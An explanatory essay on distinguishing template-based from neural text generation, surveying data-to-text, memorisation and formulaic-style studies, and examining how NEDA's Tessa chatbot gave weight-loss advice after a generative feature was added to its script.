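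Programs that generate language can also fill slots. Seven of the twelve neural entries, Sheff2 among them, replaced the names of the restaurant and the nearby landmark with placeholders before training. The network generated a sentence about NAME and NEAR, and a simple program then inserted "Cotto" and "The Bakers". That last step was ordinary slot filling, but no one had written the sentence around the slots in advance. An assessor who finds a slot-filling step in a product's code therefore also has to find out where the surrounding text came from before classifying the component as scripted.

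### Neural networks trained on template text

The E2E systems learned from human writing. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Data-to-Text Natural Language Generation*, Jagfeld, Jenne and Vu (2018) tested what a network does when trained only on text from templates.

The researchers used two templates for restaurant descriptions. Template 1, taken from TUDA, begins with the restaurant's name, as in "NAME is a pub", and gives the customer rating before the location. Template 2 begins with the type of place, as in "The pub NAME", and gives the location before the rating. The researchers filled each template with the facts from 2,261 training records. They trained one network on texts from Template 1, another on texts from Template 2 and a third on both sets. They repeated the single-template sets so that all three networks had the same amount of training text.

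Then they gave each network ten new records and examined its 30 highest-ranked texts for each record. The networks trained on a single template followed it every time. The network trained on both templates kept to one or the other in its top two texts for each record. But more than 5% of its lower-ranked texts combined the two, for example by opening like Template 1 and then giving the location before the rating. These combined texts appeared for six of the ten records, and about two-thirds of the combined texts described the restaurant correctly.

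A program that stored the two templates as whole passages could never produce these mixtures. The network could, but its top-ranked text for each record always followed one of the two templates. Its lower-ranked texts or random samples would reveal the difference. Ten records are too few to estimate how often the network mixes templates, but one clear mixture shows that it can.

The same experiment shows that a text can follow a template and still get facts wrong. The network trained on Template 1 gave a fully correct text as its first choice for only eight of the ten records. Of the 30 texts it produced for each record, fewer than two on average were correct, though all 30 followed the template. A working template program copies the facts from the record into its slots, but the network had to predict them, and it sometimes omitted a fact or added one that wasn't in the record.

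### Templates and large language models

The E2E results and the experiment by Jagfeld and colleagues are dated, since the networks were small and trained on only one narrow task. Large language models write far more fluently, so readers are even less likely to spot a factual error by its style.

Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text*, collected ratings of short biographies written by people, a template program and a neural system. The human texts averaged 3.54 out of 5 for quality, the template texts 3.74 and the neural texts 3.64. Dropped or invented facts in the neural texts were not significantly associated with low ratings. In one neural text, a footballer made his debut "in a 2-2 win over Manchester City", yet the text still averaged 3.7 for quality. Only 29 raters passed the attention check, but the result is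 a reason to count factual errors directly rather than rely on general ratings of quality.

Two studies from 2025 provide such counts for rule-based programs and a large language model. Both used WebNLG, a collection of facts paired with texts. For example, the facts (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) could become "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." In both studies, language models wrote the rule-based programs, which then ran without any language model.

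In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had Llama 3 70B read training examples and write a short piece of Python code for each combination of facts that the existing rules didn't cover. A typical rule rearranges the facts and fills a template. Experts then checked 75 texts from each system. They found major hallucinations (not slips such as misspelt names) in 13% of the rule-based texts and 7% of those that Llama wrote directly. The difference is only about five texts, but it shows that rules don't guarantee accuracy. The researchers suspect that the rules inherited mistakes from the language model, which had written some of the training examples as well as the code.

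Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, added more testing to the process. One language-model agent wrote test cases, others designed and coded the program, and another analysed failures and sent the code back for repair. Here experts checked 100 texts from each system:

| System | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
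| Rule-based program written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted directly | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| BART, a smaller language model trained on the task | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

The rule-based program did at least as well as the large language model in every column. A true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce zero errors in 100 texts. Llama 3.3, also used as an automatic judge, found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the program's texts and 4.4% of prompted Llama's texts on the full WebNLG test set.

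The comparison changed on other data. When the researchers switched the names in the records, which made the facts false in the real world, the judge found unsupported facts in 20.9% of Llama's texts and 6.9% of the program's. Real-world facts that Llama had learned probably interfered, which can't happen to a program that contains no such facts. With fictional names, however, Llama had the lower rate, at 1.8% against 3.6%. Llama was also much more grammatical on this extra data. Some of the rule-based programs failed there because their code couldn't handle the date format.

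These results support using rules for stable data in a known format where an invented fact would be harmful. They don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would compare, since Llama 3.3 is well behind them. More recent error counts come from small samples. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators marked errors in the output of four systems on a diagnostic set of 12 examples. Factual errors in texts based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, were too rare in this sample to give stable statistics.

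When the code is available, another practical way to tell rule-based output from generated output is to look for the line of code that produced a particular word. A language model has no line that an engineer could delete to remove one word from one reply. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 of the program's texts, each with one word highlighted at random, and asked which line had produced that word. Each answer was checked by deleting the line and running the program again to see whether the word disappeared. The engineers succeeded every time, averaging 9.6 seconds per word. They also repaired every omission the experts had found, usually in less than five minutes.

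A person can review such a program in full only if it is small enough. The programs in this second study averaged 168 lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. Warczyński and colleagues' system had about 110,000 rules with a median length of five lines, or very roughly half a million lines of code. It is a scripted system, and an engineer can trace any error in it, but probably nobody will read all of its templates before users see the output.

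## Do language models fill in memorised templates?

Engineers can trace a rule-based program's words to lines of code, but they can't do this with a language model. If the model's training text is public, though, researchers can search it for sentences the model wrote. They can then test the old suspicion that a language model also fills in ready-made sentences, and differs from a script only in how many it has.

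*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". In the title, "stochastic" means governed by chance, and "parrots" refers to repeating what one has heard.

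Describing language models as "stochastic parrots" makes a claim about method and a claim about meaning. It doesn't equate them with scripts such as ELIZA's, which contains no learned probabilities. Bender objects to looser versions of the phrase. In a 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, she denies ever saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot". She wanted a vivid way to describe what large language models do when people use them to produce text.

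Some leaders in AI have replied that people repeat what they hear too. Bender answers, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and because they intend to communicate. Comparing texts can't settle that dispute, since two identical sentences can have very different causes, but it can test the claim about method. Because people also reuse phrases, the comparison has to show whether models do so more than people.

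### How much of a sentence is new

Take the sentence "The heron borrowed my umbrella yesterday". Suppose the training data contain "the heron" and "borrowed my umbrella yesterday", but never "heron borrowed". The n-gram novelty of the sentence then depends heavily on n:

| Length of sequence (n) | Sequences in the sentence | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
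| 4 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

One unusual pair of words makes every five-word sequence containing it new. High novelty among long sequences is therefore easy to reach, and it is weak evidence unless compared with the novelty of human text.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared model-generated text with human writing using a set of tests called RAVEN. They studied three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, plus GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model was given the openings of 1,000 texts that were not in its training data and generated roughly 1,000 more words for each. The baseline was the original human-written continuations.

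In the Wikipedia experiment, 6% of the word pairs in the human continuations were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% for people and 17% to 22% for models. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was slightly more novel than the human text. The models kept to familiar short combinations and joined them into unfamiliar longer ones, which is close to the idea of "stitching together".

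Some of this caution comes from the sampling routine, which allowed only the 40 most likely words at each step. McCoy and colleagues also tried other settings, scoring each word by the length of the shortest new sequence that ends in it, up to a maximum of five. A higher score means that the word continues a longer familiar sequence. In the example, "borrowed" scores 2, "my" 3, "umbrella" 4 and "yesterday" 5. With a looser sampling routine, GPT-2 averaged 4.41 and the human text 4.47, so GPT-2 copied no more than people did, and its text was only slightly less predictable to another model than the human text was. The Wikipedia models never matched their human baseline on both measures at once.

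### Whole sentences and new words

McCoy and colleagues also asked whether models were "just inserting words into memorized templates". They used a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree, and removed the words from each tree. If a model were filling in sentence-length templates from its training text, the bare trees of its sentences would also appear in that text.

Between 74% and 78% of the sentences from the Wikipedia models had a syntax tree that did not appear in the training data, compared with 76% of the human-written sentences. The figure was 64% for GPT-2 and 61% for people writing on the web. The railway template would score zero on this test, because all its announcements have the same tree as the stored sentence.

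The result rules out whole-sentence templates as the models' usual method, but not smaller templates, since a long sentence can have a new tree even if every phrase in it follows a familiar pattern. Single grammatical links, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In the Wikipedia models' text, 7% to 8% of these links were new, compared with 13% in the human text.

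GPT-2's invented words give more evidence of how it combines the parts. It builds words from smaller pieces, so it can write words that never occur in its training data, such as "IKEA-ness". McCoy and colleagues judged 96% of these well formed, against 99% of the new words in human text. GPT-2 chose correctly between -s and -es in 72 of 74 new plurals. One of its texts contains "LHAW", which is not in the training data, and a few words later GPT-2 wrote the plural "LHAWs".

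A script could also form plurals, by adding the letter s after a slot. Some of GPT-2's mistakes even look like a script's. For example, it wrote "752th", which is what the template "[number]th" would print. Subject-verb agreement is harder to explain with templates. One sentence begins with "The Huamangas", a plural that wasn't in GPT-2's training data. A long clause with three singular nouns follows, and GPT-2 then correctly writes "have", not "has". A program needs something like a grammar to do this reliably, and nobody programmed one into GPT-2.

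GPT-2 did less well with meaning. One of its texts describes a 4ml tank that holds 10.4ml of liquid. When it gave the full name for a new acronym, the acronym suited the name only 28% of the time, compared with 81% in human text. These errors fit Bender and colleagues' claim about meaning, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a poor guide to how well current models handle meaning.

### Formulaic grammar

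RAVEN left open whether models rely on phrase-sized patterns. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns by replacing every word with its part of speech and searching for sequences of four to eight tags that recurred across a collection of texts. They counted the 100 most frequent sequences as part-of-speech templates.

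Two phrases can have the same sequence of parts of speech but almost no words in common. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both consist of a determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective and noun.

Shaib and colleagues asked language models to summarise film reviews, news articles and medical studies, and compared the results with summaries written by people. The table shows results for four of their ten writers, using templates six tags long. "Share" is the percentage of texts with at least one template, and "density" is the number of templates per 100 words.

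| Writer | Film: share | Film: density | News: share | News: density | Medical: share | Medical: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 4.0 | 36% | 1.3 | 83% | 4.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 97% | 4.1 | 91% | 2.5 | 74% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99% | 15.1 | 83% | 2.4 | 99.5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 4.1 | 91% | 2.6 | 96% | 1.1 |

Models are often more formulaic than people, but the difference depends on the genre and the model. The shares for films and news are far higher for the models than for people, but longer texts have more chances to contain a template. The density figures adjust for length. On films, the gap between people and either OLMo or GPT-4o almost disappears, while Llama-3 still uses nearly four times as many templates as people. On news, all three models use about twice as many as people. On medicine, people use more than any of the three, because reviews of medical evidence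 follow a fixed format.

More randomness in sampling barely helped. Across nine settings, between 96% and 98% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template.

OLMo's training data are public, so Shaib and colleagues could search them for the source of the model's patterns. They listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags in a sample of 10 billion tokens. About 75% of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. (The paper's abstract instead describes the comparison figure as the share for human-authored text.) The model also picked up these patterns early. In the first saved version, after 4 billion tokens of training, they were already much more predictable to the model than other sequences.

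The 75% figure concerns grammar, so it is not the share of OLMo's writing that was copied word for word. With 36 tags there are about 2.2 billion possible sequences of six, so a list of 50,000 holds only the most common patterns in the language. Any writer who mostly uses ordinary grammar would score highly. The finding shows that OLMo relies on common constructions, as one would expect of a system that learns probabilities from text.

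A text can be new in its words but formulaic in its structure. One of OLMo's summaries of the film *The Last Black Man in San Francisco* includes the phrase "creates a unique and intense viewing experience". The summary does not occur in the training data, but the grammatical pattern of "creates a unique and intense viewing" (verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun) appeared 103 times in 500 outputs. A reader would see nothing odd in one summary but would start to recognise the pattern after reading fifty.

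The order of ideas can be formulaic as well. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) labels what each part of a comforting reply does. The vast majority of the models' replies followed one pattern. They paraphrased what the person had written and validated the person's feelings, sometimes added encouragement, and then moved on to advice or information. The researchers fitted the pattern to one set of replies, and it held up about as well on another. This kind of template doesn't fix the wording, and a reviewer who knew it would still not know what advice a user might get.

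### The same phrases from different companies

Some formulas do consist of particular words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines a book written by a language model, *The Inner Life of an AI*, in which "despite these challenges" appears 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty times.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares a collection of model-written English with a matching human one. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the models' text and 7 times in the human text. The phrase appears mainly in models trained to follow instructions, across several companies, and is rare or absent in base models. The paper's explanation is that companies often train on text from other models, so a stock phrase can spread from one to the next. This is plausible, but the counts don't prove it. Together with the OLMo results, the counts suggest that models learn their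 grammatical habits early in training and acquire some of their stock phrases later.

Models also push different people's writing in the same direction. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. When people revised essays on their own, the share of any word class typically changed by less than 5%.

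These results seem to conflict with those of another study. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) analysed news writing with a detailed grammar of English. It found that human journalists differed more from one another than a human and a model did, and that the model resembled an "average" author. But an average author would be very noticeable across many articles, because one model repeats the same habits in all of them, while different journalists have different habits. Readers can therefore get a strong impression of templates even when each of the model's texts is grammatically unremarkable.

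### Copied passages

Language models sometimes reproduce memorised text. All the models tested in RAVEN occasionally copied passages of 100 words or more, and in several cases an entire GPT-2 output of over 1,000 words was in the training data. Repetition in the training data seems to be the main cause. The Wikipedia training text contains 159 articles about individual races in the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many sentences recur across them. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word passage from these articles, which occurs 56 times in the training text.

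Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo part of each of the 50,000 most common 100-word sequences in its training data, and it continued the sequence word for word in 5.3% of cases. This rate does not describe ordinary use, because the test prompted the model with the text it was most likely to have memorised. An earlier study they cite estimated that memorised text made up at least 1% of the training data.

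They then relaxed the test to count a continuation as memorised if its parts of speech matched those in the training text, even where the words differed. This raised the figure to 6.4%. The extra cases are the closest thing in this research to a model filling slots. One training passage gives the average asking rent for industrial buildings in Peterson as $5.94 per square foot, and $5.63 for "Class B" buildings. OLMo reproduced the wording but wrote "Class A" and gave both rents as $13.92. In another case, it kept the sentence but swapped in synonyms, changing "shy, redundant" to "timid, recursive".

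The rent passage reads as if it came from a property website's template. If it did, OLMo learned the template from text the template had produced, as the networks trained by Jagfeld and colleagues did. Cases like these are evidence for the sceptics, but they are uncommon. Even in a test designed to find them, they added about one percentage point beyond exact copying.

### Copies in other words

The synonyms show a weakness of n-gram novelty, which counts paraphrased training text as new word sequences although the content is old. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the novelty of content instead in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data.

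The method has three steps. A program converts the model's text and every chunk of the training data into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieves the 100 chunks closest to the text. A slower, more precise program then compares shorter pieces of the text with those chunks and keeps the best match for each piece. Finally, the researchers divide the resulting similarity score by the typical score of human writing that the model never saw. If a piece of model text scores 0.66 and human pieces of the same length typically score 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.1, so the model's text is somewhat closer to the training data than human text typically is.

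When the models continued a passage by a human author, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more, so their text was about as derivative as people's, even with paraphrases counted. Without a passage to continue, they stayed closer to their training data, though less so as the text got longer. Correct answers to school mathematics problems also stayed close to the training data, since the number of ways to write a correct solution is limited.

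Models trained to follow instructions gave more novel answers than base models, even among answers scored as correct, but some of the extra novelty may be error. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked what happens if you swallow gum. The base model replied that it is not harmful, with a calibrated score of 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both replies as correct, but the second hardly matches the reference answer, which is that the gum passes through.

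Larger SmolLM2 models wrote less novel text than smaller ones, but the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters, and some of the mathematics comparisons used fewer than 50 correct answers. Whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown. Outsiders also cannot repeat these comparisons on models whose training data is private.

### New sequences and good writing

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that novelty is a sign that a writer is doing more than recombining. In the study, 26 professional writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two OLMo models had written on the same subjects. They judged whether highlighted expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context and seemed original. Expressions that met all three criteria counted as creative.

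N-gram novelty is a weak signal of creativity. About 91% of the judgments on expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not rate them creative, but the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original, so the top quarter did somewhat better than average. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One of these, from a human author, was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", in which every word is ordinary.

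In the OLMo models' text, the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. Human text showed no such effect. In a small follow-up with ten more passages, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is surely new, but the writers judged that it didn't fit. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for people.

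Measures of formulaic grammar did no better at predicting what readers like. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compares readers' ratings of 200 short stories with seven automatic measures, three of them based on part-of-speech templates. Half the stories came from an online writing forum and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and how elaborate readers found a story. Readers gave the two groups similar marks for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. A language model acting as judge gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, so asking a model whether a text is original is not a good substitute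 for asking readers.

### A habit and a stored template

The sceptics are right about small units. Language models favour word pairs and constructions that are common in their training data, and they sometimes repeat whole passages. But the stronger claim, that a model is an enormous script, doesn't fit the RAVEN results. A store of sentences, however large, cannot by itself supply new sentence structures or the right verb for a noun it doesn't contain. "Haphazardly" also seems wrong for a system that makes a verb agree with its subject across a long clause. These studies barely address meaning, so they don't refute what Bender and colleagues say about it.

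A learned habit and a stored template can both produce the same sentence thousands of times in a row, but they differ in what can come next. After WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM, ELIZA can only print the user's own words with the pronouns swapped. A language model can continue "a testament to the" in many ways, and everything earlier in the conversation affects which are likely. The sampling routine may rule out some continuations, but it makes that selection again at every step, and a different conversation leaves different tokens available.

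A repeated pattern in a product's output shows a reviewer only what its replies are usually like, whereas a template in its code shows the form of every reply it can produce. If a model follows a comforting formula in 999 replies out of 1,000, someone who reads 500 replies has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing nothing else, and could easily conclude that the replies are scripted. Over a million replies, about 1,000 would depart from the formula, and nobody would have read them in advance.

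Errors also have different sources, as they did in the networks trained by Jagfeld and colleagues. If a property website's template prints the wrong rent, an engineer can correct the faulty record it used, but OLMo's $13.92 did not come from a record.

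## Tessa: a scripted health chatbot that was given generated replies

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, took a chatbot called Tessa off its website because the chatbot had given weight-loss advice to people with a history of eating disorders. Clinical researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, and at first neither they nor NEDA could explain where the advice came from. The company that ran Tessa later said it had added a feature that generated answers.

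### The scripted version

Tessa was based on Student Bodies, an online course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy to prevent eating disorders. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged users and gave them feedback, but moderators cost too much for a course meant to reach many people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they tried to automate part of the moderator's job. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as healthy eating, exercise and critical comments, and named the new version Body Positive. Tessa, a chatbot from the company X2AI (later renamed Cass), delivered the conversations in a fixed order by text message or Facebook Messenger.

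Each conversation mixed prepared messages with open questions, which users answered in their own words. X2AI's platform added features such as a crisis module and a response to swearing, both triggered by keywords. An algorithm on the platform sorted users' answers into positive, negative and unsure, so that the researchers could write a different reply for each. This version of Tessa was scripted, since rules and a classifier chose among replies that people had written. Chan and colleagues call it rule-based, but add that it should count as a "hybrid model" because the platform's monitoring functions used AI.

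Tessa received 52,129 messages from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020. Each month, seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts, which included about 105,000 messages from Tessa, and read them for faults. The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months.

### Approved replies, wrong recipients

Many of the faults were misplaced praise. The researchers wanted Tessa to be encouraging, so they followed many questions with "Great!" or "Wonderful!" When Tessa asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves, one user answered that they hated their appearance, that their personality "sucks", that their family didn't like them and that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

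Tessa also asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One user wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and the prepared reply began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, someone typed "Don't eat" and got a message congratulating them on their hard work.

A clinician who read the script before release could reasonably have approved every one of these lines. "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" is a kind thing to tell someone who has just listed a few, but Tessa sent it to someone who had written something else. In the Woebot trial, the remark about drinking and good memories was itself a bad sentence, so a reviewer of a script could have deleted it. A reviewer can read every reply in a script but can't check each one against everything a user might type.

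The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and added replies for negative answers. After the change, Tessa would thank a user who typed "Don't eat" for thinking about the question. This reply no longer praises the plan but still doesn't address it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Keywords caused a different kind of mismatch. One user resolved to avoid negative talk about bodies because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, and Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the exchange looped for ten more lines until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left. The researchers switched off triggers unrelated to the course. They kept the crisis module despite its false alarms because it might catch a real emergency.

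From 10 March 2020, the team found only a few minor errors in 26,305 further lines of user comments. That is reassuring, but the team relied on each reader's judgment and didn't check whether two readers would flag the same reply. An earlier abstract of the paper by Chan and colleagues reported no evidence that fixing the replies had improved users' outcomes. The published version omits that analysis and justifies the repairs as plainly sensible.

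### The trial

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of the scripted version with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used the chatbot, the others went on a waiting list, and the researchers followed both groups for six months.

Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. General symptoms of eating disorders also fell more at three months (0.29 standard deviations), but not at six. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far women had absorbed the ideal of thinness.

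At six months, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 80% of the waiting-list group had remained free of one, for example, their odds would be 4 to 1. The chatbot group's odds would then be about 8.5 to 1, which means about 89% would have remained free of one.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because it can't show whether the script helped or whether any friendly, regular messages would have done as well. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) suggests comparing such chatbots with one that gives unrelated advice. Still, Tessa had much better evidence behind it than most health chatbots, and NEDA agreed to offer it on the NEDA website, as MDedge reported.

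### The upgrade and the harmful advice

NEDA launched Tessa in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already have one. Cass ran it for NEDA at no charge. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the component as an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used a generative model.

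When users asked the scripted Tessa something outside its script, it sent canned text such as "I'm still learning so I don't have a good answer for that yet." These replies were frustrating but harmless. A feature that answered such questions would have seemed a clear improvement.

In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, that it would wind the service down and move towards Tessa. Press reports in late May prompted many people to try the chatbot. One of them, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to advise losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring body fat with skin-fold calipers. When Maxwell replied that she had used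 calipers during her eating disorder, Tessa suggested where to buy some, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice after telling Tessa that she had gained weight and hated her body. The replies recommended seeing a health professional, and the same calorie figures appear in plenty of ordinary diet advice. But Conason said that any focus on deliberate weight loss makes an eating disorder worse.

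According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, a NEDA executive at first called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then deleted her own comments after seeing screenshots. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the screenshots.

### Conflicting explanations

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had agreed to run the course with "zero opportunity for generative programming". In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she quoted Rauws as saying he was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. She also blamed "bad actors" for trying to trick the chatbot.

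Trickery could not fully explain the diet advice. A user who tricks a scripted system can make it send a prepared reply at the wrong moment, as happened many times in the researchers' transcripts, but can't make it send a calorie target that isn't in the script. Either someone had added the diet advice to Tessa's stored text, or another component was writing replies. The questions that Maxwell and Conason published were also ordinary ones.

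Thompson told VentureBeat that replies had gone off message in only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). That would be about 25 bad replies, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the messages were generated answers. If only 500 were, 25 bad ones would be 5% of them. Rauws gave The New York Times the same percentage, also without a count of generated answers.

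Cass and NEDA also disagree about who authorised the upgrade. Rauws says it was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal, "We were not consulted about that and we did not authorize that", and added that NEDA thought the original closed system was still running. The press reports don't quote the contract. Both accounts could be largely true, since the contract may have allowed Cass to upgrade its software without notifying NEDA.

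An older complaint shows that the authorship of even the scripted part was uncertain. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps. Rauws told Michigan Public that the text was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said that her team had not written it. Again, both may be right, because Cass's platform already had modules that the researchers had not written. The line could have come from one of those, though nobody has confirmed this.

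Whether such a reply is rule-based or generated makes a large difference to the people who have to fix it. Ostroff argued that it makes no difference, and she is right as far as the person reading it is concerned. But an engineer can delete a stored line and be sure that the chatbot won't send it again. Rauws says that Cass also corrected a generated answer "right away" earlier in 2023, after NEDA reported it (Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means). If so, that correction did not stop the same feature from producing the diet advice in May.

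### Do bad replies rule out a script?

After the scandal, some researchers reread the earlier studies and doubted that Tessa had ever been scripted. Sharp, Torous and West write that Tessa and similar chatbots are "not truly rule-based as evidenced by sometimes inappropriate responses". They cite the cheerful reply to the user who hated their appearance.

The inference fails because a bad reply is evidence against a script only if a script is less likely than a language model to produce it. Scripts are very prone to replies that don't fit the user's message, because the scriptwriter writes each reply before knowing what the user will say. If there is only one reply, every user gets it. A language model can also reply badly, but it computes its reply from what the user wrote. A script is therefore at least as likely as a language model to give a reply that doesn't fit, and quite possibly more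 likely.

The transcripts contain better evidence, and it favours a script. Three other users answered the same question with remarks such as "I don't have anything", and all three received the same two sentences, word for word. Suppose a generative system would send exactly those sentences to one in ten such users, an invented and probably generous figure. The chance that all three would get them is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand, whereas a script with a single reply at that point would send them every time.

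Sharp and colleagues also point to a description of Tessa as having a "proprietary AI algorithm" that helped it to deliver "nuanced responses". In a fuller account, Chan and colleagues explain that the algorithm detected whether a user's answer was positive, negative or unsure. Software other than the researchers' hand-written rules therefore sometimes influenced the choice of reply, and in that strict sense "not truly rule-based" is fair. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't inspect it, so its accuracy is hard to judge. It made mistakes, and once treated "No, sorry" as a yes. But nothing in the description suggests that it wrote any text. If a question had three prepared replies, a reviewer could still check every possible reply by reading those three.

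The algorithm did not cause the cheerful reply either. Tessa originally gave one standard response to that question. Chan and colleagues list valence detection among the remedies, and they used this AI to stop Tessa from praising people who had written that they hated themselves.

*Private Yet Social* (2024), a study of chatbots and recovery from eating disorders, makes the opposite mistake. It presents the case as a warning about "LLM-based chatbots", meaning those built on large language models. Cass spoke only of a generative model, and the label obscures that much of Tessa was still scripted. Shortly before the withdrawal, a WIRED journalist received a message that began "My main purpose right now is to support you", according to a report that the Houston Herald republished. The same sentence appears in the researchers' transcripts from 2019 and 2020. So by May 2023 Tessa combined scripted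 and generated replies, and a tester could easily see only the scripted ones. Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body" and got no proper response.

### Evidence about a replaced component

The trial and the transcript review tested prepared replies. When Cass let a generative model answer some of the users' questions, that evidence didn't apply to the generated answers, even though the chatbot kept its name, its web page and much of its script. Sharp and colleagues rightly say that results from a rule-based chatbot don't carry over to an AI one, and that results from an AI chatbot don't necessarily hold after a software upgrade.

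The trial may still have been a fair guide to what some users could expect. A woman at risk who worked through the eight conversations, and never asked a question that reached the new feature, would have had much the same experience as the women in the trial. But the trial provided no evidence about the diet advice, and it would have been a poor guide for Maxwell in any case, because the course was meant to prevent eating disorders in people who didn't have one.

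No trial had validated the generated replies that failed, but commentators still treat Tessa's trial as evidence about the whole product. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in the treatment of eating disorders, cites the 2023 suspension as proof that flaws can occur despite "validation through randomized controlled trials". In the press reports, Rauws defended the generated replies by citing restricted data sources, disclaimers and other guardrails, but no study of the replies themselves.

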